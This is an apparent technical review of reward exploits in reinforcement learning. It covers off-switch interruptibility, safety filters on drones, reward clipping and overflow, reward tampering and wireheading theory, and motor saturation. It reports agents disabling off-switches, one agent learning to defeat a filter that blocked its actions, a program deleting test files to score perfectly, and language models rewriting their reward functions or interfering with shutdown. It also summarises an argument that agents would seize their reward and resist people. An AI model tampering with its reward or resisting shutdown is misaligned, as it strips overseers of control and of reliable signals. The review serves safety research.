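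Q-learning still learns a value of 2, because its formula uses the best next action even when an interruption replaces that action. It keeps entering the state where the operator can stop it. Sarsa learns the lower value and stays out of that state, so the operator can't stop it. Safe-Sarsa fixes this by taking the next action in the formula from the agent's own policy, as Virtual Sarsa does.

Some writers had argued that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because being switched off lowers its expected reward. Orseau and Armstrong give a counterexample by proving a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent. This agent learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, although no computer could run the agent itself. The proof shows that intelligence alone does not make an agent resist. It gives little reason to expect the same of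 agents trained in other ways, as the evolved policy in the supervisor experiment demonstrates.

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa also require a finite number of states, a way back from every state, and endless exploration. A robot that can fall down the stairs and break has no way back from that state, so it doesn't meet these conditions. Sometimes a designer also wants the agent to take interruptions into account. If an operator switches a robot off at 2:00 every night, the robot should put down whatever it is carrying by 1:55. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

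Langlois and Everitt were also unsure about algorithms that adjust a policy directly, a family that now includes PPO. They tested REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this kind, on a machine that tends to execute whichever actions the policy makes least likely. The three actions had rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa put all their probability on the first action and averaged a reward of −0.46. Evolution strategies put most of theirs on the worst action, which the machine therefore seldom executed, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its probability between the first two actions and averaged −0.54. Its behaviour matched none of the others, and Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

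### The off-switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small off-switch test. An agent has at most 100 steps to cross a grid to a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point per step. The direct route passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent until the episode ends. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption, but reaching it takes extra steps.

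Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour to disable the switch takes 14. The detour always earns 50 − 14 = 36. The direct route earns 40 if the agent is not interrupted and −100 if it is, for an average of −30, so the reward strongly favours disabling the switch. Leike and colleagues therefore also scored agents on a hidden measure that counts only uninterrupted episodes, in which the direct route scores higher.

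"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested two deep learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on tasks where the reward leaves out something the designers want. Both agents learned to raise the visible reward but scored poorly on the hidden measures. This was expected, because neither algorithm has a mechanism for handling such omissions.

When Langlois and Everitt used a slightly modified version of the test and treated the interruption as an override, the algorithms divided as the theory predicts. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa tended to leave the button alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies pressed it. Individual runs of Virtual Sarsa switched between the two strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attributed to a fixed learning rate. Leike and colleagues had suspected that the difference depended on whether an algorithm learns only from its current policy's behaviour, as Sarsa does, or can learn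 from any behaviour, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns only from its current policy's behaviour but tends to ignore overrides, as Q-learning does.

A second grid contains a bottle of whisky on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards a random action replaces the agent's choice 90 percent of the time. Here the results are the other way round:

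| Algorithm | Disables the off-switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

An algorithm that ignores overrides leaves its off-switch alone but also fails to protect itself from damage. Designers can get the right behavior in both grids by recording the executed action in the off-switch grid and the proposed action in the whisky grid, but they have to know in advance which overrides the agent should ignore.

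The same incentive appears outside toy grids, as in the 2026 work on emergency stops mentioned earlier. In some shutdown experiments on language models, the models also interfered with the mechanism meant to stop them.

### Safety filters on robots

No person could check the commands of a drone that receives 50 of them per second, so roboticists use automatic safety filters. Masking works if there is a short list of possible actions. For continuous commands, such as a motor's thrust, a filter can replace an unsafe command with one from a fallback controller, or it can project the command onto the safe set, which means choosing the safe command closest to it:

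executed action = the safe u that minimises ‖u − a‖²,

where a is the proposed action. Some filters combine the two. The one in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches for the nearest safe action and uses a fallback policy if it finds none.

A command can be harmless now but make a crash inevitable a moment later. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) therefore uses a predictive filter, which simulates the next 20 time steps and accepts a command only if a safe course remains available afterwards. Some earlier filters check only the next step, so they can't guarantee that a safe course will remain.

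An agent can learn to get past the filter on its actions. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which a neural network learned to block an agent's dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that defeated the network.

### When many proposals become one action

Projection can also remove information an agent needs to improve. Suppose a filter limits a car's steering to 10 degrees, and the best angle on a certain bend is 5. Whether the policy proposes 29, 30 or 45 degrees, the car steers at 10 and the reward is the same. All three proposals are too large, but a small change to any of them leaves the reward unchanged.

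*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this "action aliasing" and compares two places to put the filter. If the filter belongs to the environment, the algorithm simply observes that different proposals have the same return. If it belongs to the policy, the algorithm calculates how the return changes with the proposal by the chain rule:

d(return)/d(proposal) = d(return)/d(executed angle) × d(executed angle)/d(proposal).

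At 30 degrees the last factor is zero, so the whole gradient is zero, even though the first factor correctly indicates that a smaller angle would be better. A policy with a lot of randomness may occasionally propose less than 10 degrees and discover the improvement, but one that always proposes about 30 is stuck. This is a fault, because the agent gains nothing by being stuck.

A penalty on the correction restores the missing slope. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues train on

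reward − α × ‖proposed action − executed action‖²,

where α sets the size of the penalty. In the steering example, the squared correction is 400 for a proposal of 30 degrees and 361 for 29, so the smaller proposal now scores better. Training can move the policy down to 10 degrees, and from there the ordinary reward leads it to 5.

Another approach gives the agent only safe actions to choose from. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) describes ATACOM, a method that treats the constraint as a surface and lets the robot move only along it. But digital controllers move in small straight steps, which gradually leave a curved surface. On a sphere of radius 1, for example, a sideways step of 0.1 ends 1.005 from the centre. ATACOM adds a correction that pulls the robot back, and in simulated air hockey this kept violations small but not zero. ATACOM also guarantees safety only from one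 step to the next. The article gives the example of prey that avoids every predator at each step but can still run into a trap.

### Learning to depend on the filter

A filter that repairs every bad command also reduces a controller's need to learn good ones. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this with a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor drone, which had to fly a figure of eight in 5 seconds. It earned up to 1 point per step for staying close to the path, for a maximum of 250. The position limits were 5 percent tighter than the path, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break them.

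The team trained some policies without a filter, penalizing violations for only some of them. They trained others with the filter on, penalized its corrections, and started episodes only from states it could certify as safe. They then tested every policy with the filter on and off. The returns in the table exclude the penalties.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
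| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy with the best filtered score, trained with a small penalty (α = 1), lost 85 percent of its return when the team switched the filter off. A penalty that small did little to steer training toward commands that worked without the filter. At α = 10, the average return stayed the same without the filter, but its standard deviation rose from 14 to 50. Every kind of policy violated the limits when flying unfiltered.

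Adding a filter after training caused a milder problem. The policy trained without filter or penalty dropped from 222.1 to 200.2, partly because it had learned to fly in ways the limits forbid. It also tended to chatter, meaning the commands jumped about as the policy kept pushing against a limit and the filter kept pushing back. Training through the filter at α = 1 more than halved the average rate at which the commands changed.

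Training with the filter improved safety more than it improved the final score. With the filter, 0.22 percent of training steps broke a limit, compared with 82.8 percent with neither filter nor penalty. The return was less than 4 points higher than with the best unfiltered training, a small gain given a standard deviation of about 14. Each training step took roughly five times as long, though the drone needed fewer steps.

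The team then flew a real Crazyflie around a simpler course worth up to 375 points. Policies trained with the filter at α = 1 averaged 316.1 points over five flights, compared with 311.7 for policies trained with a violation penalty of 1 and 263.5 for policies trained with neither. The filter's guarantee holds only while the hardware stays within a set distance of the model's predictions. The largest error the team measured was 0.1267, but they set this distance at 0.0515 because there were many outliers, so the filter cannot guarantee safety during the largest errors.

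Dependence on a filter is harmless as long as the filter always works and nobody removes it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume that it stays on, and *Turning Safety into Competence* uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a proof that filtering need not limit the performance a policy can reach.

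*FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward so that safety and task performance do not compete, and trains the policy through a learned filter. Its equivalence result requires a perfect filter, but the paper acknowledges that the learned one is only an approximation, so the result does not guarantee that the deployed controller is safe. If such a filter misses a dangerous command, the reward will not have discouraged the policy from proposing it.

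Some policies do learn to need less correction. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter heavily changed a policy's planned paths for a drifting car early in training, but changed them much less later on. That is encouraging, but the drone results suggest checking more directly by switching the filter off in a simulator and seeing what the policy does.

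### The StarCraft hand-over

The warehouse robot lost reward when it was interrupted, which gave it an incentive to avoid interruptions. The StarCraft II agents described at the start of this report had an incentive to seek them, because the game's built-in AI fought better than they did.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a benchmark in which a separate learning agent controls each unit in a small battle. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers who trained agents on it, told Dharna and colleagues that the team thought the rising rewards showed progress until they looked at the behaviour and saw units leaving the zone where the training software controlled them.

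In Langlois and Everitt's terms, the executed action outside the zone no longer depended on the policy. Winning inside the zone required precise commands and coordination between several agents, but to win outside it, they only had to walk to the edge. This exploit required both a reward for winning and a boundary that passed control to a competent substitute.

What the agents could learn from the battle after leaving would again depend on which actions the software recorded. If it stored the built-in AI's commands as the executed actions, Q-learning could in principle have used them as examples of good play. If it stored only the agents' own choices, Q-learning would have credited the win to the walk to the edge. The rising rewards made training look successful, but counting the commands that came from the learned policy would have exposed the problem immediately.

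## Rewards as stored numbers: clipping, overflow and tampering

Training software can change a reward before the agent learns from it, either on purpose or because the number does not fit the format that stores it. Atari agents trained on capped rewards learned to treat a large prize like a small one. An evolved controller for aircraft brakes earned a near-perfect score by making the simulated forces too large to store. Some researchers also expect capable agents to take control of whatever produces their reward.

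### Clipped rewards in Atari games

Atari games score on very different scales. A rally in Pong is worth one point, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. This makes it hard for a program to learn many games with the same settings, because larger rewards cause larger adjustments to its neural network. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) therefore counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1 during training. The paper acknowledged that this might hurt performance, since the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

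The better-known 2015 version of the agent, called DQN (for deep Q-network), clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that such an agent can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, even if they come from very different situations.

Clipping can change which policy is best. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man has time either to eat three pellets worth 25 points each or to catch one ghost worth 1,600. On the real score, the ghost is worth 1,600 and the pellets 75, but clipping reduces each reward to 1, so the pellets are worth 3 and the ghost 1. Ignoring the ghost is a mild exploit in this report's terms. It results from combining a sensible score with a limit that engineers added to keep learning stable.

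Agents trained with clipped rewards nevertheless play many games well. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that many Atari games happen to suit a strategy of collecting as many rewards as possible, whatever their size.

### What happened without the clip

Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, removed reward clipping from Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, on 57 Atari games. Without clipping or a replacement for it, the typical size of a learning update varied between games by a factor of more than a million, so any one step size was far too large for some games or far too small for others. Doubling the learning targets makes updates in a network's lower layers four times as large, because both the errors and the last layer's weights double.

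Their solution, Pop-Art, rescales the learning targets instead of clipping the rewards. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets, and trains the network on

normalised target = (target − μ) / σ.

Changing μ and σ would normally change all the network's predictions, including the correct ones. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the weights w and bias b of the last layer at the same time:

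new w = (σ / new σ) × w

new b = (σ × b + μ − new μ) / new σ.

Suppose μ is 0, σ is 10 and the network's output is 0.5, which stands for a value of 5. If a large reward raises σ to 100, the adjustment shrinks the output to 0.05, which still stands for 5. Pop-Art reduced the variation in typical update size to a factor of less than 100 for most games. It does not alter the rewards, so a ghost is still worth 64 pellets.

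The table shows raw scores for some of the games whose scores changed most. It also includes Ms. Pac-Man and Time Pilot, the two games whose play van Hasselt and colleagues describe.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | Clipped | Unclipped, with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
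| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

The unclipped agent matched or beat the clipped agent on 32 of the 57 games. It learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man but did worse than random play in Star Gunner. On a scale where random play is 0 and the human tester is 100, the median change was only +0.4, while the mean was +34 because scores rose so much in a few games.

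In Time Pilot, an agent trained on the real score earned fewer points than one trained on clipped rewards. The unclipped agent quickly shot the mothership, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more over a long game. Van Hasselt and colleagues attributed this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents consider only about the next dozen seconds. Clipping had compensated for that short horizon by reducing the reward for shooting the mothership.

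The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward clip, because the unclipped agent also used Pop-Art and dropped a second clip that limited the size of the errors it learned from. The change in Ms. Pac-Man is easy to attribute to the rewards because the agent's behaviour changed in the predicted way, but the collapse in Star Gunner has no such explanation.

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) later confirmed that scale matters. Without clipping, the agents it compared learned nothing on at least half the Atari games unless they used Pop-Art. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the leading Atari agents that followed used another method, which shrinks large learning targets more than small ones. A square root, for example, would turn targets of 1 and 1,600 into 1 and 40, so the larger one would still count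 for more.

Researchers still clip rewards. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) does so when training its Atari agents, though it reports their real scores. Reward scale also remains a problem, even in tiny games. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), A2C scored 0.993 on the game Catch with ordinary rewards but only 0.002 when the rewards were 1,000 times larger. Pop-Art raised the second score to 0.996. When the rewards were 1,000 times smaller than normal, A2C played about as badly as a random agent with or without Pop-Art.

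### When adding a reward changes nothing

Rounding can also remove information about rewards without warning. The usual 32-bit format has 24 significant bits, so it can store every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. Just above that, neighbouring numbers are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 should give 16,777,217, which is exactly halfway between two numbers the format can store. The standard rule for ties picks the one whose last significant bit is zero, which is 16,777,216, so the total stays the same even if 1 is added another million times, one at a time.

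If a game awards 1 point per step, runs at 60 steps per second and keeps its score in this format, the score stops rising after about 78 hours. Atari agents receive the increase in score as their reward, so an agent trained on this game would earn 1 for each good step before that point and 0 for every step afterwards, however well it played. Further training would then stop improving its play and gradually lower its estimate of the value of good play toward zero.

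Smaller formats reach this point much sooner:

| Format | Significant bits | Total at which adding 1 has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 53 | about 9,000 trillion |
| 32-bit | 24 | 16,777,216 |
| float16 | 11 | 2,048 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 256 |

If a program gave a walking robot a survival bonus of 1 per step and kept the total in bfloat16, a robot that fell at step 300 and one that stayed up for 1,000 steps would both score 256. An evolutionary algorithm that compared only these totals would rank the two robots equally.

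Discounting usually keeps returns well below the limit. But a large reward can erase a small one in a single addition. Near 1,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so if a designer adds a bonus of 0.01 for smooth movement to a prize of 1,000,000, the total is rounded back to 1,000,000.

These losses are faults, since the agent gains nothing from them. The examples are arithmetic, not reports of real incidents. Rounding in the probabilities that language models assign to words is a more practical problem. Programmers can prevent lost points by keeping totals in 64 bits or by storing each reward separately. They can also use compensated summation, which keeps the part lost to rounding in a second variable and adds it back later.

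### The evolved aircraft brake

A number can also be too large to store. In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, used an evolutionary algorithm to write programs that control the brakes of an aircraft arresting system (*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, 1998). A landing aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to tape on two drums. Every 10 metres of cable, the program sets the brake pressure on the drums for the next 10.

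The aircraft weigh between 4 and 25 tonnes and arrive at 30 to 100 metres per second. The program has to stop each one within 335 metres without putting more than 360 kilonewtons on the cable or tape, subjecting the pilot to more than 2.8 g, or exceeding the structural limit of the aircraft. The highest kinetic energy allowed is 88.1 million joules. Stopping an aircraft with that much energy within 335 metres takes an average force of at least 263 kilonewtons, so a program has little room to make up for braking too gently at first. The simulator gave penalties for missing these requirements, and a perfect program would have a total penalty of zero.

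Feldt expected the search to take many generations. Lehman and colleagues, including Feldt, recount that it almost immediately produced programs with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. Nobody could find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, which suggested that the problem was in the simulator. The programs were braking so hard that the force on the hook exceeded the largest number the simulator could store. The stored value rolled over to zero, so the simulator calculated no stress on the aircraft, cable or pilot.

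Whole-number formats typically roll over when they overflow. An 8-bit counter, for instance, runs from 0 to 255 and then returns to 0. Standard floating-point arithmetic instead gives infinity, which should have earned the worst possible score. Lehman and colleagues call the case a floating-point overflow but do not identify the faulty calculation. One possible cause is a conversion from floating-point to whole numbers.

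This was an exploit, because selection favoured the violent braking for its score. It depended on both a score that rewarded low forces and a number format that recorded an enormous force as zero. A wider format would have made overflow harder to reach. Counting any overflow as a failed landing, or suitably capping the brake pressure, would have removed the benefit.

Feldt (1998) warns that the program that evaluates candidates must be free of errors, because every candidate depends on it. The 80 programs in that paper failed an average of 13 percent of 10,000 test landings, and the best failed 4 percent. These less impressive results suggest the loophole was no longer open.

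Evolved systems can also exploit small numerical errors. When Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures, his simulator calculated motion in simple time steps, and its errors grew when body parts moved fast. Lehman and colleagues report that some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which gave them energy with no physical source and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

### The argument that agents will seize their reward

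Feldt's programs corrupted a stored number by performing their assigned task badly, but a program with access to files can interfere with its score more directly. In one experiment with GenProg, which evolves software repairs, the score depended on how closely each program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. Lehman and colleagues describe how one program deleted those files. The test then had nothing to compare the outputs with and gave every program a perfect score.

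*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses "wireheading" to mean interference with how a reward is computed or observed, and treats it as a special case of reward hacking. In other reward hacking, the reward correctly measures what its designers specified, but they specified the wrong thing. A better specification can fix that problem but not wireheading, because a wireheading agent bypasses the specification. The paper therefore argues for designs in which agents cannot gain control of their reward signals.

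Theorists have argued that sufficiently capable agents would tamper deliberately. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave idealised agents access to a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its observations with any others. An agent that plans to maximise the reward it observes would use the box to observe the maximum reward for ever. They concluded that an agent seeking to reach goals or predict accurately would use the box too, and that only an agent seeking knowledge would not, because invented observations would teach it nothing about the world. In a loose parallel from practice, Dharna and colleagues' collection includes AI systems that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside video games, which gave a false appearance of success.

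*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between changing the reward function and changing its inputs. A cleaning robot could rewrite the program that scores it, or it could cover the camera that looks for dirt. If the robot judges plans by the reward function it will have afterwards, it has a reason to install one that gives higher scores. If it uses its current function, it has no reason to do so, because the floor would still be dirty.

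Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses: its reward is the number on the box, or its reward is whatever number the camera sees. It can tell them apart by holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera. Their argument rests on six assumptions, in summary:

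1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward.
2. It understands when an experiment is worth the cost, and acts accordingly.
3. It has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. The experiment costs little under either hypothesis.
5. An agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably find a way to intervene in its reward.
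6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably defeat people who try to stop it.

If all the assumptions hold, the agent learns that the camera determines its reward, takes control of it, and keeps using resources to protect it from people who might want it back. The third assumption is questionable because designers might find a way to build in the preference they want. The sixth depends on the agent being much more capable than the people opposing it.

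### Does training produce agents that want reward?

These arguments concern an agent that predicts its future reward and chooses actions to increase it. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes that ordinary training produces such an agent. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both, for example by taking the reward for eating pizza instead of the pizza itself.

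His case is easiest to see in the rule that REINFORCE uses to update a policy:

change in policy = step size × advantage × gradient of log π(a | s).

The reward affects only the advantage, which the program calculates after the agent acts. The policy network does not have to receive the reward as an input or represent it. Training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded action, which might be a tendency to approach pizza. If the agent never tampers with its reward during training, tampering never receives a positive advantage, however much reward it would have brought.

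In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the claim to algorithms that adjust a policy directly without a model of the environment, such as PPO and REINFORCE. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* contrasts his view with that of the writer Gwern, who argues that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. The clearest examples are agents that plan by predicting the reward of each possible action and choosing the action with the highest prediction. Ring and Orseau's agents plan this way, so Turner's argument does not apply to them.

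Part of the disagreement is about whether "target" means what the training algorithm selects for or what the trained policy pursues. Training selects for reward even if the policy has no concept of it. Feldt's programs were small arithmetic trees that could not represent their own score, yet evolution still produced programs that exploited the overflow. An agent trained with PPO could likewise learn to tamper if it did so once by chance and earned more reward as a result. Turner's argument is a good objection to the stronger prediction that an agent will start tampering as soon as it is clever enough, even if nothing like tampering ever earned reward in training.

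### Does a cap remove the incentive?

Clipping limits how much reward an agent could give itself by seizing the reward channel, but the agent could still gain from tampering. Suppose the reward cannot exceed 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, so the return cannot exceed 100. An agent that earns 0.9 per step by doing its job has a return of 90, and tampering would raise that by 10, to 100.

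The cap does make risky tampering less attractive. Suppose people catch a tampering agent with probability p and switch it off before it receives any reward. Tampering then has an average return of 100 × (1 − p), which exceeds the return from honest work only if p is below 10 percent. Without a cap, an agent that could award itself 1,000,000 per step would still gain on average from tampering even if it escaped detection only once in a million attempts.

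If honest work already earns the maximum, tampering cannot increase the reward for any step, but it might make the maximum more certain. If honest work has a 99 percent chance of bringing the full return and controlling the camera has a 99.9 percent chance, taking control is still slightly better. Cohen and colleagues make this point about their own example, in which the reward never exceeds 1. Feldt's score was also bounded, since no program could do better than zero penalties, but the search still exploited the overflow.

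The training algorithm can also cancel the effect of a cap on rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a tampered answer with a reward of 1 gets the same advantage whether the three honest answers in its group each have a reward of 0.9 or 0.

To keep an agent from rewriting its reward function, Everitt and colleagues propose having it judge plans by its current one. This works only for agents that plan, and it does not stop them from covering the camera. To address that, they propose basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation, which helps only as far as those beliefs are accurate. A simpler protection, which also suits agents that do not plan, is to keep the scoring program and the reference answers where the agent cannot change them. This would have prevented GenProg's programs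 from deleting the files, and counting a missing file as a failure would have made deletion pointless.

### Evidence from language models

Denison and colleagues tested language models for reward tampering in 2024. They trained the models on tasks that became progressively easier to game, then gave them new tasks in which they could rewrite their own reward function. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that some models did so in less than 1 percent of attempts, although nobody had trained them to. Neither retraining the models not to game the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the tampering.

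According to the review, this sequence of tasks was artificial and might not arise in normal training. The review also covers a 2025 study in which Bondarenko and colleagues found specification gaming in reasoning models. It describes the combined evidence from the two studies as consistent but weak. They show that language models can behave this way, but not whether they would do so under natural conditions.

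A rate below 1 percent is far too low to make these models reward optimizers in Turner's sense, which requires a reliable preference. Tampering this rare could still matter during training. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a batch of 1,000 attempts would contain about one case on average. If the model could change its reward, and the change earned more than honest work, the algorithm would have an example to reinforce in most batches.

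## Robot motors: torque limits, vibration and heat

Policies trained in simulation often command the maximum torque a motor can exert, because their reward seldom penalizes effort. On a real robot, such commands can shake the frame, drain the battery and overheat the motors until the robot shuts down. Engineers have had some success with penalties for abrupt commands and for the motor temperature that a gait will eventually produce.

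### From policy output to motor command

A motor accepts any value within a range, so a policy that drives one must choose a number rather than pick from a short list of actions. The neural network usually outputs an average command and a spread, and the program draws a random number from the bell curve they define. It then clips the number to a fixed range, often −1 to 1, and scales it to suit the motor.

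On some robots the result is a torque, or turning force. On many legged robots it is a target angle for a joint, which a simpler controller converts into a torque:

torque = k₁ × (target angle − actual angle) − k₂ × joint speed.

The constants set how stiffly the joint pulls towards its target and how strongly it resists movement. A target far from the joint's current position produces a large torque, up to the motor's limit. A command is saturated when it is at the end of its range.

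Heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the torque. Suppose a cart has to travel 1 metre and stop, and at full force its motor changes the cart's speed by 1 metre per second every second. Accelerating at full force to the halfway point and then braking at full force takes 2 seconds. The same trip at half force takes 2.83 seconds but produces only 35 percent as much heat, so a reward for speed favours the trip that heats the motor more.

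### When the best command is a limit

Let a be the motor command, between −1 and 1, and let x be the future reward gained per unit of push in the positive direction. If the reward function doesn't penalise effort, the best policy maximises a·x, so it commands 1 whenever x is positive, however small, and −1 whenever x is negative, which engineers call bang-bang control.

A penalty proportional to the size of the command changes the problem to maximising

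a·x − c·|a|.

For positive commands this equals a·(x − c), which increases with a only if x is greater than c. Negative commands work the same way in reverse. The best command is therefore 1 if x is above c, −1 if x is below −c, and 0 in between. The penalty switches the motor off when pushing would achieve little, but otherwise the motor still pushes at full strength.

Squaring the command in the penalty does. The slope of

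a·x − c·a²

is x − 2c·a, which is zero at a = x/(2c). If that value lies outside the range, the best command is the nearest limit. The table shows the best command for c = 1.

| Gain per unit of push, x | No penalty | Penalty on size | Penalty on square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) derive these results for whole trajectories, where x depends on everything the robot will do afterwards. They assume the command affects the motion in direct proportion. Mathematicians had already shown in the 1950s and 1960s that bang-bang control is often the fastest way to reach a given state.

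### Controllers that can only use the extremes

Seyde and colleagues tested how much intermediate motor commands matter by replacing the bell curve with a weighted coin toss, so that each motor could receive only its minimum or maximum command. They tried this with four learning algorithms on standard simulated tasks such as walking, running and swinging up a pole. The restricted controllers generally did about as well as the ordinary ones, which could choose any value but also used mostly extremes, especially in the walking and four-legged running tasks.

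One exception that fits the derivation well is a task where a cart swings up a pole and balances it, with a reward that includes a penalty for effort. Both kinds of controller swung the pole up with extreme commands. The ordinary controller then balanced it with commands close to zero, while the restricted one could not issue small commands and kept incurring the penalty.

The controllers restricted to extreme commands might have succeeded only because such commands produce more exploration during training, which could make up for a worse final policy. To check this, the team trained new controllers to imitate an ordinary one that had already learned its task. The imitators limited to extreme commands did well on every task except the humanoid, so the intermediate commands had contributed little in most tasks.

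The two kinds of controller also coped equally well with changed masses, extra friction and delayed or noisy sensors. Seyde and colleagues suggest that a robot's dynamics smooth out the jumps in its commands. These results are good evidence about the benchmarks but not about real machines, because a score that measures only walking speed does not reflect wear. The team warns that these controllers could damage real hardware.

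An effort penalty can also prevent learning. In tasks where reward was rare and effort was heavily penalized, the ordinary controllers learned to save effort and never found the reward. The restricted controllers solved the same tasks because they could not save effort. On a simulated four-legged robot, penalties made the commands smaller and smoother, but the robot could score lower on the original reward.

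Saturated commands are an exploit when they raise the score, as they do here. On a real robot, they also overheat the motors. The overheating adds nothing to the score, but it results from behaviour that training selected. It depends on a reward that ignores effort, a command limit high enough to cause harm, and motors that heat up faster than they cool.

### Vibration and smoothness penalties

Some controllers use extreme commands even when gentler ones would score better. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) describes a tiny task in which the agent sees its distance from a target and should move by that distance. The agents instead learned something close to on-off control, which made them oscillate around the target. The oscillation is a fault in this report's terms because it earned no extra reward. The researchers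 suspect that agents pick up the habit early in training and cannot escape it.

Steep responses also amplify sensor noise. Suppose a drone is level but its sensor reading flickers between 0.01 and −0.01. A switch-like controller outputs commands of 1 and −1, while a controller whose command equals the reading outputs 0.01 and −0.01.

The team's method, called CAPS, subtracts two penalties from the training objective:

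objective = usual objective − λ₁ × ‖π(s) − π(s′)‖ − λ₂ × ‖π(s) − π(s̃)‖.

Here π(s) is the command in state s, s′ is the next state, and s̃ is a randomly chosen state close to s. The first penalty discourages sudden changes in commands over time, and the second discourages different commands in nearly identical states. Both act directly on the policy, so the algorithm does not have to learn from rewards that smooth commands are better.

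Mysore and colleagues tested this on a real quadrotor drone that had to rotate at the rates a pilot requested. They compared it with a conventional PID controller, the same type that is also used to adjust penalty weights, and with the best policy from Neuroflight, an earlier project that had tried to get smooth control with an elaborate reward. The roughness score below is higher when the motor commands oscillate more strongly and rapidly.

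| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Roughness × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| PPO, penalty over time only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| PPO, penalty for similar states only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| PPO with both penalties (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

With CAPS, the drone drew 79 percent less current than with Neuroflight and 40 percent less than with the PID controller. It followed the pilot's commands less accurately, but still accurately enough to fly. All ten policies trained with CAPS could fly, whereas only a few of Neuroflight's could, and some of the others overheated the motors or made the drone unflyable.

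CAPS also used a simpler reward than Neuroflight, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the smoothness penalties. The rows with one penalty are more informative. Penalising only changes over time left the commands fairly noisy on the real drone, and penalising only different responses to similar states hurt accuracy most. In simulated benchmarks, CAPS made commands smoother for all four algorithms on all four tasks. It often lowered the reward slightly on a pendulum task, but raised the average reward on a four-legged walker.

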